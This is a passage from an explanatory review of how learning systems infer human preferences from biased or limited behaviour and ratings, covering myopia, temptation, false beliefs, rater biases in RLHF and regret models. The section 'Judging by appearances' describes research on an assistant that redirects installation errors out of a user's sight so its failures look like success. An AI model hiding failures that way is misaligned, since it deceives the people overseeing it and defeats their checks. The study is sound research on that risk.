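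With enough data, the learner did better with some biased or noisy people than with a perfect optimiser, whom Chan and colleagues had expected to be the easiest to learn from. Every kind of departure except loss aversion had at least one strength at which this happened. After 30 steps the best was optimism at ω = 3.16, a strength at which the person in the earlier example would treat even odds as 96%. Next came the illusion of control at n = 0.1 and noisy rationality at β = 10. The label "illusion of control" is misleading at n = 0.1, since this person thinks she has hardly any control. These were the best strengths out of a range, and many others made inference worse, especially the extreme ones.

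Behaviour is informative when it changes with the reward. In a second experiment, simulated people crossed a small icy grid with holes and two rewards. The perfect optimiser went the long way round a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether the other reward was worth 1 or nothing. A person who looked only five steps ahead went for the smaller reward only when it was worth 1. The learner could therefore work out what the smaller reward was worth only from the short-sighted person's route. Random errors help for a similar reason.

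Chan and colleagues also prove that in some decision problems a perfect optimiser reveals nothing about her reward function, while some biased person reveals it completely. They prove the same for noisy rationality. The proofs show that such cases exist, but not that they are common.

In the driving experiment, a simulated driver had to merge into traffic. The driver had one of four reward functions and planned three, five or seven steps ahead.

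| Measure | Three steps ahead | Five steps ahead | Seven steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.690 | 0.824 | 1.383 |
| Information gained | 0.696 | 0.562 | 0.004 |
| Similarity of inferred and true reward | 0.999 | 0.940 | 0.350 |
| Return from the inferred reward | 0.939 | 0.981 | 0.856 |

Watching the driver who planned seven steps ahead taught the learner almost nothing about which of four candidate reward functions she had, because she merged between the same two cars under all of them. The learner's log loss stayed close to 1.386, the value for giving all four equal probability. Drivers with shorter horizons left the road to overtake if their reward function put enough weight on speed, and merged otherwise. That difference lowered the log loss to 0.690, about the value for two equally likely candidates.

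The last two rows come from a second inference method. Shorter horizons also did better with this method, although the return was highest at five steps rather than three. The longest horizon tested was seven steps, and a driver who planned further ahead might have behaved differently.

All of this assumes that the learner knows the bias. Chan and colleagues also tried a learner that assumed noisy rationality with β = 10, whatever the simulated person was like. It did far worse than a learner with the correct model, and in some cases worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior.

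The example of the near and far rewards shows how observing a person can make a learner's estimate worse than its prior. Suppose x is equally likely to be 2, 6, 10 or 14, and, as before, its true value is 10 and the person's γ is 0.7. She takes the 4. A learner that assumes γ = 0.95, with random error at β = 1, lowers the probability of the true value from 25% to under 2%, while one that assumes γ = 0.7 lowers it only to 24%. If she makes the same choice again, the first learner lowers that probability further.

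The comparison is somewhat unfair to the noise model, because Chan and colleagues fixed β at a high value. Fitting β generally helped when Ghosal and colleagues simulated short-sighted people. Chan and colleagues therefore show the danger of assuming an arbitrary noise level, but not that a calibrated noise model would do as badly.

A learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did better than one that treated the person's errors as noise. The learner also did better when it confused the two kinds of myopia, assuming a low γ for a person with a short horizon or the reverse. A designer who knows only that people are short-sighted can therefore gain something from modelling their short-sightedness. But the designer needs a precise model of the bias to learn more from a biased person than from a perfect optimiser. The designer could instead learn the bias from data,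 but Chan and colleagues describe the benefit of doing so in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) as very limited.

Simulation can't show which of these biases people have, how strong they are or how they combine. Each simulated person had a single bias that followed its formula exactly, but a real person might be optimistic about some risks, pessimistic about others and short-sighted only when tired. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, so that a robot can learn more from them, but they didn't test whether people can do that reliably.

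### Temptation and false beliefs

The hyperbolic formula above does not capture people's well-known tendency to change their minds as a reward gets close. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. When the thirtieth day comes, she takes the $100 after all. In Chan and colleagues' formula, one more step of delay turns a value V into V / (1 + kV). The larger of two values stays larger, so a person who follows this formula never reverses such a choice.

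Evans and colleagues model preference reversals by dividing each reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay measured from the moment of choice. With k = 1 per day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person prefers $100 now. Thirty days earlier, the $100 is worth 100/31 = $3.23 and the $110 is worth 110/32 = $3.44, so the person prefers the $110.

The designer must then decide what the person expects of her future self. Evans and colleagues model a naive person, who thinks she will later weigh things as she does now, and a sophisticated person, who predicts her own changes of mind. Their examples involve two branches of a doughnut shop and a vegetarian café. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doughnut is worth 4, the café is worth 9 and k is 1 per minute. One branch is five minutes away. The direct route to the café takes eight minutes and passes the other branch after six. A back street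 reaches the café in ten minutes.

The naive person compares 4/6 = 0.67 for the nearer doughnut with 9/9 = 1 for the café, and sets off along the direct route. At the door of the second branch, a doughnut is worth 4 to her and the café, two minutes on, is worth 9/3 = 3, so she goes in. The sophisticated person knows that she would do the same on the direct route. Going to the café by the back street is worth 9/11 = 0.82 to her, which beats the nearer doughnut, so she takes the long way round.

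Neither route makes sense for a perfect optimiser with fixed tastes. If the naive person wanted a doughnut, she walked past a closer one, and if she wanted the café, she never got there. Under the time-inconsistent model, the café must be worth more than 1.5 times a doughnut to her, because she set off for it, but less than three times a doughnut, because she gave in at the doughnut shop door.

The machine doesn't know in advance whether someone is naive, sophisticated or simply erratic. Evans and colleagues therefore infer the person's type together with her rewards, her beliefs, the value of k and her level of random error. Beliefs matter because a different belief can explain the same route. If the long way round also passes a noodle shop that has closed, she may have wanted noodles and not known it was closed. The method keeps both explanations and gives each a probability.

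In one example from Evans and colleagues, the person eats at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, taking the long route to the café. A model without time inconsistency infers that she prefers doughnuts. Their method gives a 59% probability that she prefers the café, and a higher probability if the designer initially considers large random errors unlikely. The conclusion is weak because it rests on three trips, but it favours the café even though she ate there less often.

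To check such inferences, Evans and colleagues asked people to judge the same episodes. In one experiment, 120 people who were told that the walker knew the area and had chosen the café before rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. In another, 71 people wrote their own explanations without that background. They mentioned preferences and false beliefs most often, and time inconsistency less often. For each route, the model's top three of four explanations matched people's.

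For the three trips, 54% of 50 judges thought the person preferred the café. Evans and colleagues give a margin of 7 points, but the usual 95% margin for 50 people who each answer once is about 14 points. The result is therefore compatible with an even split, though it still suggests that people don't simply count choices.

Agreement with human judges is also limited evidence that a model's inferences are correct. It can show that the model reasons about temptation as people do, but the judges could share the model's mistakes. The walker in these episodes was a drawing, so there were no real preferences to check the inferences against. Evans and colleagues list finding an alternative to human judgement as a priority.

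### Wrong beliefs about how things work

People can be wrong about what their actions do, as well as about facts such as whether a shop is open. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, cite a classic finding that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia when they judge how objects move. Someone who makes this mistake while steering a drone will keep overshooting, and a machine that assumes she understands the physics may infer that she likes to overshoot.

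This is again an error in P in the Bellman equation, but unlike optimism, it has no formula that specifies its form. Reddy and colleagues assume that the person acts almost optimally given her own beliefs about the consequences of her actions, and they estimate those beliefs from what she does.

Reddy and colleagues do this on tasks where the machine already knows the reward. If it had to infer beliefs and rewards together, a crash could mean that she misjudged the controls or that she wanted to crash. One known task isn't enough, because her actions would fit the belief that every action leads straight to the goal, so they use several tasks with different goals. They can also restrict the beliefs they consider to outcomes that some action could really produce, which helps when her beliefs are not too far from the truth.

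In a simulated grid, a standard method failed to recover people's rewards when they had wrong beliefs about their controls. It succeeded after Reddy and colleagues estimated those beliefs on known tasks and put them into the human model. A method that learned rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than estimating the beliefs first.

Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. The players crashed often, apparently because they underestimated gravity. Their actions best fit a belief that the game ran more slowly than it did. The researchers used this estimate in a system that worked out where a player expected each key press to take the craft, then chose the action that would take it there under the real physics. With this help, the players landed more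 often and crashed less. Their agreement that the craft carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

The craft was also 30% slower on average with assistance, which might make it easier to land regardless of what the player believes. The study didn't test whether better estimates of a person's beliefs lead to better estimates of what she wants, so the evidence for that comes only from simulation.

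A person's beliefs may also change as she practises. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that Reddy and colleagues, like Evans and colleagues, assume that the person's policy stays fixed. If a new player is still learning the controls, an estimate from her first ten games may be wrong by her fiftieth.

### People who stop planning early

Someone can know exactly how the world works and still plan badly, because working out the best plan takes too long. Horizon-limited myopia is a crude model of this, in which the person ignores everything past a fixed number of steps. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models the search itself. The simulated person looks for a route to her goal until she reaches a randomly drawn search limit, follows the most promising partial plan, and then plans again.

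A machine can recognise a goal from a failed attempt if it allows for people who stop planning too early. In one puzzle, a player must collect keys to open the doors in front of three gems, and each key works only once. She uses her first key on a door that brings her closer to the blue gem, then finds that she needed two other keys first and can no longer reach it. A method that assumes every goal is achievable can't explain her moves, but if she stopped planning too early, they are clear evidence that she wanted the blue gem.

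Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their limited-search method with a noise model, which infers goals by assuming noisy rationality. They also asked eight people to guess the player's goal at intervals during ten attempts, six of which were inefficient or failed. Across all ten attempts, the people's average guesses correlated at 0.89 with those of the limited-search method and at 0.51 with those of the noise model. The noise model did poorly when a player turned back for a key she had missed, because it assigns a substantial probability to undoing a step by accident.

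They also tried the method on 30 attempts from each of five human players. Three quarters of the way through an attempt, the method ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem puzzle, with three possible goals, and 73% of the time in a word-building puzzle with five. It did this without any information about how the players planned. But five players is a very small sample, and choosing from a short list of goals is much easier than finding out how much someone values each gem.

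*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) estimates a person's planning budget together with their reward. It describes someone in a maze who chooses an orange star over a blue one when both are easy to find, but chooses the blue one when the path to the orange star is just as long but harder to work out. A limited planning budget can account for this switch. Noisy rationality can't, because it assumes that the chance of choosing an option depends on its value and not on how hard it is to find.

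The calculation could take a lot of computing time, since the machine must work out how the person would act at every possible budget. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by assuming a planning procedure that improves its answer step by step and can stop at any time. Running it once up to the largest budget also gives the answers for all smaller budgets.

The budget model predicted the next move of artificial agents in mazes 44% of the time, against 20% for the noise model, but those agents planned exactly as the budget model assumes. The gains on human data were much smaller. In a game where one person describes a colour and another picks it out, the two models did about equally well. The budget model identified 84.0% of the colours and the noise model 83.9% when players were grouped by skill. When games were grouped by difficulty, the budget model identified 82.7% and the noise model 83.5%.

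When Jacob and colleagues grouped chess players by rating, the budget model predicted 44.17% of their moves. A rival method, which varies how much a player relies on search instead of how long she searches, predicted 43.77%. As one would expect, the estimated budgets were larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in slower games. But all the players want to win, so these results are evidence about how people plan, but they don't test how well the method infers what people want.

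### Attention and changing foresight

People also simplify problems by leaving things out. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models a driver who plans as if the objects she isn't attending to weren't there. She weighs the value of noticing each object against the effort, and may also habitually ignore some kinds, such as ice.

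Banerjee and colleagues tested whether standard inverse reinforcement learning could explain a simulated driver who tended to ignore ice. They let the method fit the noise level, a rate of random choices, the discount factor and an extra reward for driving on ice between traffic cones. The fitted driver was still more erratic than the original, sometimes missed the goal, and mostly avoided an ice patch that the original often crossed. A reward function that could assign any value to any move might have fitted better, but it would have wrongly implied that the driver liked ice rather than failed to notice it.

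Their own method recovered habits of ignoring ice or cones fairly well. It did worse with habits of ignoring parked cars, because the penalty for hitting one is so large that nearly every driver pays attention to them, whatever her habits. The machine learns little about a bias from situations where the stakes are high enough to override it. They later used traffic scenes recorded on real roads, but the driver whose attention they inferred was still simulated, and her reward function was known throughout.

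Tests on human behaviour are more recent. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, used recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road on foot and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. Their method lets planning depth vary from moment to moment. It learns one reward function together with several policies, each of which adds up that reward over a different number of steps, and then estimates how much weight each policy should get in each situation.

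This method predicted 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions in episodes held out for testing, against 54.9% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. On the highway it predicted 71.8%, against 62.9%. With a single fixed depth the figures were 61.0% and 65.4%, so letting the depth vary helped in both tasks. A system trained only to copy people, without inferring any reward, did better than all of these, with 68.9% for pedestrians and 79.4% on the highway.

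It is less certain that the estimated depths measure anything stable about a person. More anxious pedestrians showed less variation in depth, but the correlation was weak (−0.30) and no longer statistically significant after Kim and colleagues controlled for the players' scores. On the highway, estimates of how much a driver's depth changed near another car also varied considerably between repeated training runs. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) aims to infer the limits on a person's planning, and notes that reward learning alone generally can't recover them.

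For a system that has to learn what people want, the inferred reward matters more than the forecast, and the better human model changed the inferred reward little. The rewards that Kim and colleagues inferred had an average correlation with the standard method's rewards of about 0.75 for the pedestrians and 0.86 for the drivers. Two training runs of the same method agreed only slightly better with each other in the pedestrian task (0.80 to 0.85) and about equally well on the highway. The standard method may have been roughly right about what these people valued despite its poor predictions, or both methods may have made the same mistake. We can't tell which from the recordings, because nobody knows the players' true reward functions.

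## People who judge badly: errors in comparisons and ratings

The walkers, drivers and players in the earlier examples revealed their preferences through their actions, while developers of language models rely mostly on raters' judgements. A rater doesn't have to plan a series of actions, so planning only a few steps ahead or misunderstanding the controls matters less. But how an answer looks can sway her, and she may not know enough to tell which answer is better.

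Take the two reports again. The overseer picked B, the long and confident one, seven times out of ten, which gave log-odds of 0.85. Suppose that length alone adds 1.5 to her log-odds of choosing B, whatever the report contains. A designer can add this to the noise model as a separate term:

log-odds of choosing B = β × (R(B) − R(A)) + b

Here b is the bias. With β = 1 and b = 1.5, the gap R(B) − R(A) is 0.85 − 1.5 = −0.65, so A is better by 0.65. If length did not affect her choices, she would pick A about two-thirds of the time.

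Changing β can't produce this result, because a positive β can widen or narrow the gap but can't reverse it. A designer who treats length bias as noise will therefore always conclude that B is better. The ten choices don't reveal b either, because they depend only on the sum of the two terms.

Hiring more raters doesn't help if they share the bias. If each rater picks B 70% of the time, the standard error of the log-odds falls from about 0.7 with ten choices to about 0.02 with 10,000, but the estimate still settles on 0.85. Taking a majority vote amplifies the bias, since a majority of eleven such raters, choosing independently, picks B 92% of the time.

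To estimate b, the designer needs pairs whose true gap she already knows. She could pad a report with sentences that add nothing and ask raters to compare it with the original. If b is 1.5, they will choose the padded version 82% of the time. But she has to be right that the padding adds nothing, and the bias may not be constant, since a reader might prefer two pages to one but still dislike twenty.

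### What a comparison measures

Even an unbiased rater may answer a different question from the one the designer intended. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that this assumption leaves out where a clip starts and ends.

Suppose a robot is four moves from a goal, with a reward of 10 for reaching it and −1 for each move. In one clip the robot takes two moves towards the goal, and in another it takes two moves away. The rewards in each clip add up to −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that raters will choose between them at random, but most people would presumably prefer the first.

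Knox and colleagues propose that people judge regret, meaning how far a clip falls short of optimal play. When every action has a predictable result,

regret = V*(start) − (reward during the clip + V*(end))

where V* is the most reward the robot could still collect from that position. At the start V* is 10 − 4 = 6. The first clip ends two moves from the goal, where V* is 8, so its regret is 6 − (−2 + 8) = 0. The second ends six moves away, where V* is 4, so its regret is 6 − (−2 + 4) = 4. The chance of preferring a clip is the logistic function of the difference in regret, which gives the first clip 98%.

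When outcomes depend on chance, the regret model scores each action by its expected result rather than its actual one. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has made a poor decision with a lucky outcome. The regret model predicts that raters will mark the purchase down, while the summed-reward model predicts they will mark it up. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

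What a learner can infer from comparisons also depends on whether raters judge summed reward or regret. Suppose we add 2 to the reward for every move, so that each move earns 1 instead of -1. If raters judge summed reward, their comparisons of equal-length clips stay the same, because both clips gain the same amount. A learner that fits summed reward therefore can't distinguish the two reward functions, even though under the new one the robot should avoid the goal and keep moving to collect reward. If raters judge regret, their answers would change, because moving away from the goal would no longer be a mistake.

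Summed reward has another problem when raters make no errors. Suppose a gamble offers even chances of winning some amount or losing 10, and a safe option is worth 0. Raters who compare outcomes without error rank the win above the safe option and the safe option above the loss, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. Their answers therefore don't show whether the gamble is worth taking, which depends on whether the win exceeds 10. Raters who judge regret would answer differently in the two cases, because they judge the decision to gamble. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret, unlike those based on summed reward, always identify a reward function with the right optimal policies, with or without random error.

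The proof applies to raters who follow the formula. To test whether people do, Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 judgements from 50 people about clips of a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. Participants first learned the rewards as sums of money and practised driving the van. The regret model predicted their answers better than summed reward did, with an average log loss of 0.57 against 0.62, where a coin toss would score 0.69. This means the regret model typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the answer a person chose, and summed reward about 54%. The difference is real but small, and both models leave most of the variation unexplained.

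The learned reward functions differed less than the theory might suggest. Both models led to near-optimal driving with large samples of the human judgements, but the regret model did so more often with small samples. The regret model assumes that raters can recognise optimal play, yet it had this advantage on a map where bad moves were easy to spot and the best ones were hard to find.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the system fits their answers as if they judged by summed reward. In the example, the best-fitting score would be 0 for each move towards the goal and −2 for each move away. These scores give good directions in that room, but they don't describe what the person values. If someone builds a wall across the direct route, the scores will still favour walking straight at it.

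### What raters think the agent can do

The regret model also assumes that raters imagine the agent acting perfectly after the clip ends. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a car that drives perfectly. If a rater prefers it for that reason, the trained car may take the cliff road, drive imperfectly and go over the edge.

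Their model keeps the regret formula but replaces optimal play with the policy that the rater believes the agent will follow once trained. Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief as the one that would lead the rater to answer the given set of pairs in the way that produces the best trained policy. She need not believe that the agent will play perfectly, because limited data or a weak learner may make that impossible.

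They then bound how much expected reward is lost when a rater holds a wrong belief. If the rater's estimate of an action's value differs from the ideal one by δ in a single situation, the trained policy loses at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.95, an error of 1 can reduce expected reward by up to 20. When there are several errors, the largest determines the bound. The theorem covers one-step clips, raters whose answers always match their beliefs, and an agent that obeys every answer. The last steps of the proof also treat the values under the ideal belief as the trained policy's true values, which the definitions don't guarantee.

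A simulation tested the idea on a small grid with two cliffs. The agent moved at random a fixed share of the time, and the simulated raters had their own belief about how often it did so. The table shows the trained agent's average return.

| Share of random moves that raters assume | Agent makes none | Agent makes 10% | Agent makes 30% | Agent makes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
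| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was the agent that made 10% random moves, for which raters who assumed a perfect agent did better than raters who knew the truth. For the two clumsiest agents, accurate beliefs beat assuming a perfect agent by only 0.37 and 1.09.

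The human study used videos from a driving simulator. One group first watched the car drive well and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips that showed only legal driving. In each pair, one car drove faster and left less room for error. People who had seen the crash chose the cautious clip more often than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched nothing.

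Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people and analysed 138, after applying attention checks and dropping a few at random to make the groups equal. They used only answers given with extreme confidence. The crash video may have changed people's beliefs about the car, but it may also have made them think about accidents in general and so prefer cautious driving by anyone. Participants' written comments suggest that they thought less of the car, but the study didn't separate the two explanations.

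Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about an agent's known limits, or showing them its latest behaviour between rounds of training. Either would make raters' beliefs about the agent more accurate. But the developer chooses which video of the agent's behaviour to show, and an unrepresentative one will shift raters' answers in the wrong direction.

### Judging by appearances

Raters often can't see everything the system did. For example, someone who gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up usually hasn't read the web pages it drew on. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what a system learns from such feedback.

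In one example, an assistant installs software on the user's computer. If the installation fails, an error message appears in the log, unless the assistant redirects the message to a place where nobody will see it. A user who sees a log without errors can't tell whether the assistant left the computer alone or failed and hid the message.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaving the computer alone is worth 0 to her and a failed installation is worth −5. She thinks that four out of five clean logs come from the assistant leaving the computer alone, and the rest from hidden failures. A clean log is then worth 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−5) = −1 to her, and a visible error is worth −5. With β = 1 she prefers the clean log 98% of the time, including when the assistant has hidden a failure. If hiding a failure has no downside for the assistant, it benefits from doing so as long as she gives the innocent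 explanation any chance.

Lang and colleagues still assume that the person is noisily rational, but they assume she compares the values she expects given what she saw. They show that ordinary training on such comparisons, which assumes she saw everything, learns how good each course of events looks to her. This holds with unlimited data if the same events always produce the same observations. The system then searches for the policy that looks best to her.

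Their main theorem shows that when such a policy isn't truly optimal, it engages in deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with an optimal policy. Deceptive inflation means making its results look better than they are. Overjustification means performing worse at the actual task in order to make a good impression, as when an assistant fills the log with needless detail to prove that it did the work. Neither definition requires the system to intend anything.

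The policy that looks best to the person, π, looks at least as good to her as the truly optimal policy, π*, but is assumed to be worse. Her net overestimation must therefore be larger for π than for π*, so π must lead her to overestimate more or underestimate less.

A person can reward concealment even when her choices are careful and rational, if she sees only part of what happens and her beliefs don't exactly match what the policy does. Lang and colleagues note that the problem would disappear if she knew the policy precisely and reasoned perfectly about its effects, but they call this case unrealistic. She could then work out the policy's average results without looking at the log. The theorem doesn't establish how often training leads to concealment in practice, which depends on what raters can see and how they interpret it.

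An overseer who reads report B without checking its references is in much the same position. If B leaves out doubts about its claims, it will look better than an honest version would, both to her and to ten colleagues who also skip the references.

A designer who knows what the person believes can include that belief in the human model. Lang and colleagues find that the comparisons then sometimes determine the value of every course of events, up to a constant that doesn't affect any choice. In other cases the values remain ambiguous, and the ambiguity can be large enough to allow an arbitrarily bad policy. For example, if a person can never tell two outcomes apart, her answers may not show how much she would mind one of them. The analysis also takes her beliefs as given, but a designer would have to find them out.

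### Rules of thumb

Raters may use only part of the information they see. In interviews about who should receive a donated kidney, some people considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, and others just counted how many facts favoured each patient. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) build a model of human decision-making from such shortcuts in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*.

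The model has two stages. First the person edits each feature separately, for instance by ignoring it, turning it into a yes or no, or giving less weight to each extra unit. Then she adds up the edited values for each option and compares the totals. In symbols,

P(x over y) = σ(Σ hᵢ(xᵢ) − Σ hᵢ(yᵢ))

where xᵢ is the value of feature i for option x, hᵢ is the editing rule for that feature, and σ is an S-shaped curve such as the logistic function.

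Cousins and colleagues derive this form from four axioms. The order of the two options must not matter. The chances of preferring x to y and y to z must together determine the chance of preferring x to z. For any option and any probability, some other option must exist that the person would reject with that probability. Finally, the effect of changing two features at once must follow from the effects of changing each alone. A weaker version of the last axiom lets some features alter the editing of others. If we add Luce's choice axiom, σ must be the logistic function.

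The result is therefore a special case of the noise model in which the reward function is made of simple, readable pieces. It would represent a fixed preference for long reports as an editing rule for length, with no way to mark that preference as a mistake.

Cousins and colleagues tested the model on choices between pairs of kidney patients. The first study had 15 participants with about 383 usable answers each, and the second had 40 with about 330 each. They also simulated five people who followed known rules of thumb. They fitted a separate model to 70% of each person's answers and used it to predict the rest.

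| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Bradley-Terry with a neural network for the scores | 90% | 78% | 77% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

On the real data, the two-stage model and plain logistic regression performed almost equally well, with standard deviations of five or six points. The low figures for Bradley-Terry are not evidence against the logistic formula, since logistic regression on the differences between two patients uses the same formula with simpler scores. The neural network may have had too few answers per person to learn from. The two-stage model's clear gain came with simulated people, who used the kind of rules it was built to find.

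The better argument for the model is that a person can read it. For one participant, it showed that past crimes hardly counted, that having one dependent instead of none mattered much more than having two instead of one, and that years of life gained mattered only if the patient had no dependents. Logistic regression did not capture the last two points and was only slightly less accurate (76% against 78%). Nobody has yet tested whether participants think these descriptions fit them, and Cousins and colleagues list such a study as future work.

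They also raise a difficulty with their axioms, which describe how a person would like to decide. Real choices sometimes depend on the order of the options or form a cycle, as when someone chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. A model that can't represent these lapses may describe how the person would like to decide better than how she does decide, or it may be wrong about both.

### Trusting a choice less when it looks biased

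A designer who wants to remove mistakes has to know which choices they are. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give that task to a language model. For each comparison, this judge reads the question, the two answers and the rater's choice. It then estimates D, the probability that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The comparison gets its own rationality level:

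β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

θ is the threshold at which β falls to one half, and k sets how steeply it falls. On their larger dataset Horter and colleagues used θ = 0.4 and k = 30. A choice with D = 0.2 then gets a β of 0.998, and a choice with D = 0.6 gets 0.002. At these settings the method comes close to deleting every choice that the judge considers biased.

Suppose three raters pick a biased answer and one picks the correct one. With β = 1 for all of them, the best-fitting gap is ln 3, or about 1.1, in favour of the biased answer. If the judge gives the three biased choices a D of 0.6 and the correct choice a D of 0.2, the best-fitting gap is about 5.6 in favour of the correct answer. Using a single β for everyone can't reverse the result this way, however low that β is.

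The tests used two existing sets of multiple-choice questions designed to provoke biases. One, BRU, has 205 questions on eight biases, such as the gambler's fallacy and the sunk-cost fallacy. The other, CogBias, supplied about 29,000 cases covering 29 biases. Horter and colleagues reduced the choices for each question to a correct answer and a biased one.

No human raters took part. The researchers simulated them by labelling the biased answer as the preferred one three times for every time they labelled the correct answer that way. They trained a reward model on these labels, with or without the adjusted β, and then trained a language model to score well on it. The measure was how often the language model chose the correct answer to new questions. These are the results for CogBias at different ratios of biased to correct labels:

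| Biased to correct labels | Fixed β of 1 | Adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3:1 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5:1 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the same language model chose correctly 42.4% of the time. Fixed values of β between 0.1 and 1 all led to the same collapse at three to one, as did random values. On BRU, a fixed β gave about 10%. The adjusted β gave 49.2%, which was 8.3 points better than the untrained model, but with only 21 test questions that gain wasn't statistically significant. Performance on a separate test of truthfulness hardly changed.

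The judge needs to consider the rater's choice as well as the question. When Horter and colleagues lowered β for every question likely to provoke a bias, whichever answer the rater had picked, accuracy on BRU fell to 9.4%. That version discounts raters who avoided the bias as heavily as raters who showed it.

The gains depended heavily on how well the judge recognised each bias. For the 21 biases it recognised more than 85% of the time, the adjusted β improved accuracy by over 80 points compared with a fixed one. For the four it recognised little better than chance, the improvement was at most one point. Horter and colleagues also corrected the judge for CogBias by checking it on 20 labelled examples of each bias and reversing its scores for any bias it consistently got backwards.

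The experiment therefore shows that a good judge can protect a reward model from bad labels when every question also has some good ones. Real raters may all make the same mistake about a question, and discounting their answers would then leave almost nothing to learn from on that question. A designer who knew the size of the bias could instead subtract it and still recover the raters' preferences. The simulated ratios also don't show how often long or confident answers mislead real raters.

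### Who decides what counts as a bias

Horter and colleagues admit that their method risks paternalism because it uses a language model to override what people explicitly chose. They argue that the method does this only where decades of psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally.

This reply works best for errors of logic. In a classic experiment, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate, and most judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Most people who make the mistake would presumably accept the correction once they saw why.

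There is no known correct answer to check an overseer's choice of report against. If she picks the longer one, she may be mistaking length for effort, or she may want the extra detail. A judge that assigns a high probability to length bias would give almost no weight to her seven choices of B and let her three choices of A decide. That gives the right report if she is fooled by length, but it discards most of what she told the system if she wants detail. The judge may also have learned from people who share her weakness for confident prose, in which case it won't flag the choices that most need flagging.

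One remedy would be to show the overseer a sample of the choices that the judge discounted and ask which she would take back. She might withdraw some after a closer reading and others because the judge's explanation was long and confident, so the designer would need a human model for her second answers too.

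## What behaviour cannot settle: separating values from mistakes

A designer who wants to correct for an overseer's bias has to know, or guess, how the overseer errs. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the overseer's behaviour alone isn't enough for a machine to learn both how she errs and what she wants, however much of it the machine sees.

Their proof assumes that the machine knows the environment and the overseer's whole policy, so it can already predict everything she will do. It only has to split the policy π into a planner p and a reward function R for which p(R) = π. But many pairs satisfy this equation, and they imply that she wants different things.

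### Five explanations of the same choices

Suppose the overseer picks report B whenever she is in a hurry and report A whenever she has time, and that she was in a hurry for seven of her ten comparisons. This is a complete policy because it specifies her choice in both situations. Each planner in the table produces these choices when combined with the rewards beside it. The last column gives the report a machine would write if it maximised those rewards.

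| Planner | Rewards in a hurry | Rewards with time | What the machine writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible: picks the better report with time, the longer one in a hurry | A 1, B 0 | A 1, B 0 | Always A |
| Indifferent: makes these choices whatever the rewards are | A 0, B 0 | A 0, B 0 | Either |
| Greedy: picks the higher reward | A 0, B 1 | A 1, B 0 | B in a hurry, A with time |
| Anti-greedy: picks the lower reward | A 0, B −1 | A −1, B 0 | A in a hurry, B with time |
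| Sensible, reversed: picks the worse report with time, the longer one in a hurry | A −1, B 0 | A −1, B 0 | Always B |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy explanations degenerate. Under the indifferent explanation, the person has no values and would have made the same choices whatever the rewards. Everything she did was good under the greedy explanation and bad under the anti-greedy one.

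The greedy explanation is believable here, since a busy person may really want a report that spares her the checking. It stops being believable when it has to explain everything she does, including forgetting her passwords.

For any policy π, there is a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives, so every reward function fits every policy. Asking the overseer what she wants doesn't solve this problem, because her answers are part of her policy. If she says that she prefers A, a planner that ignores the reward function would produce the same statement even if she preferred B.

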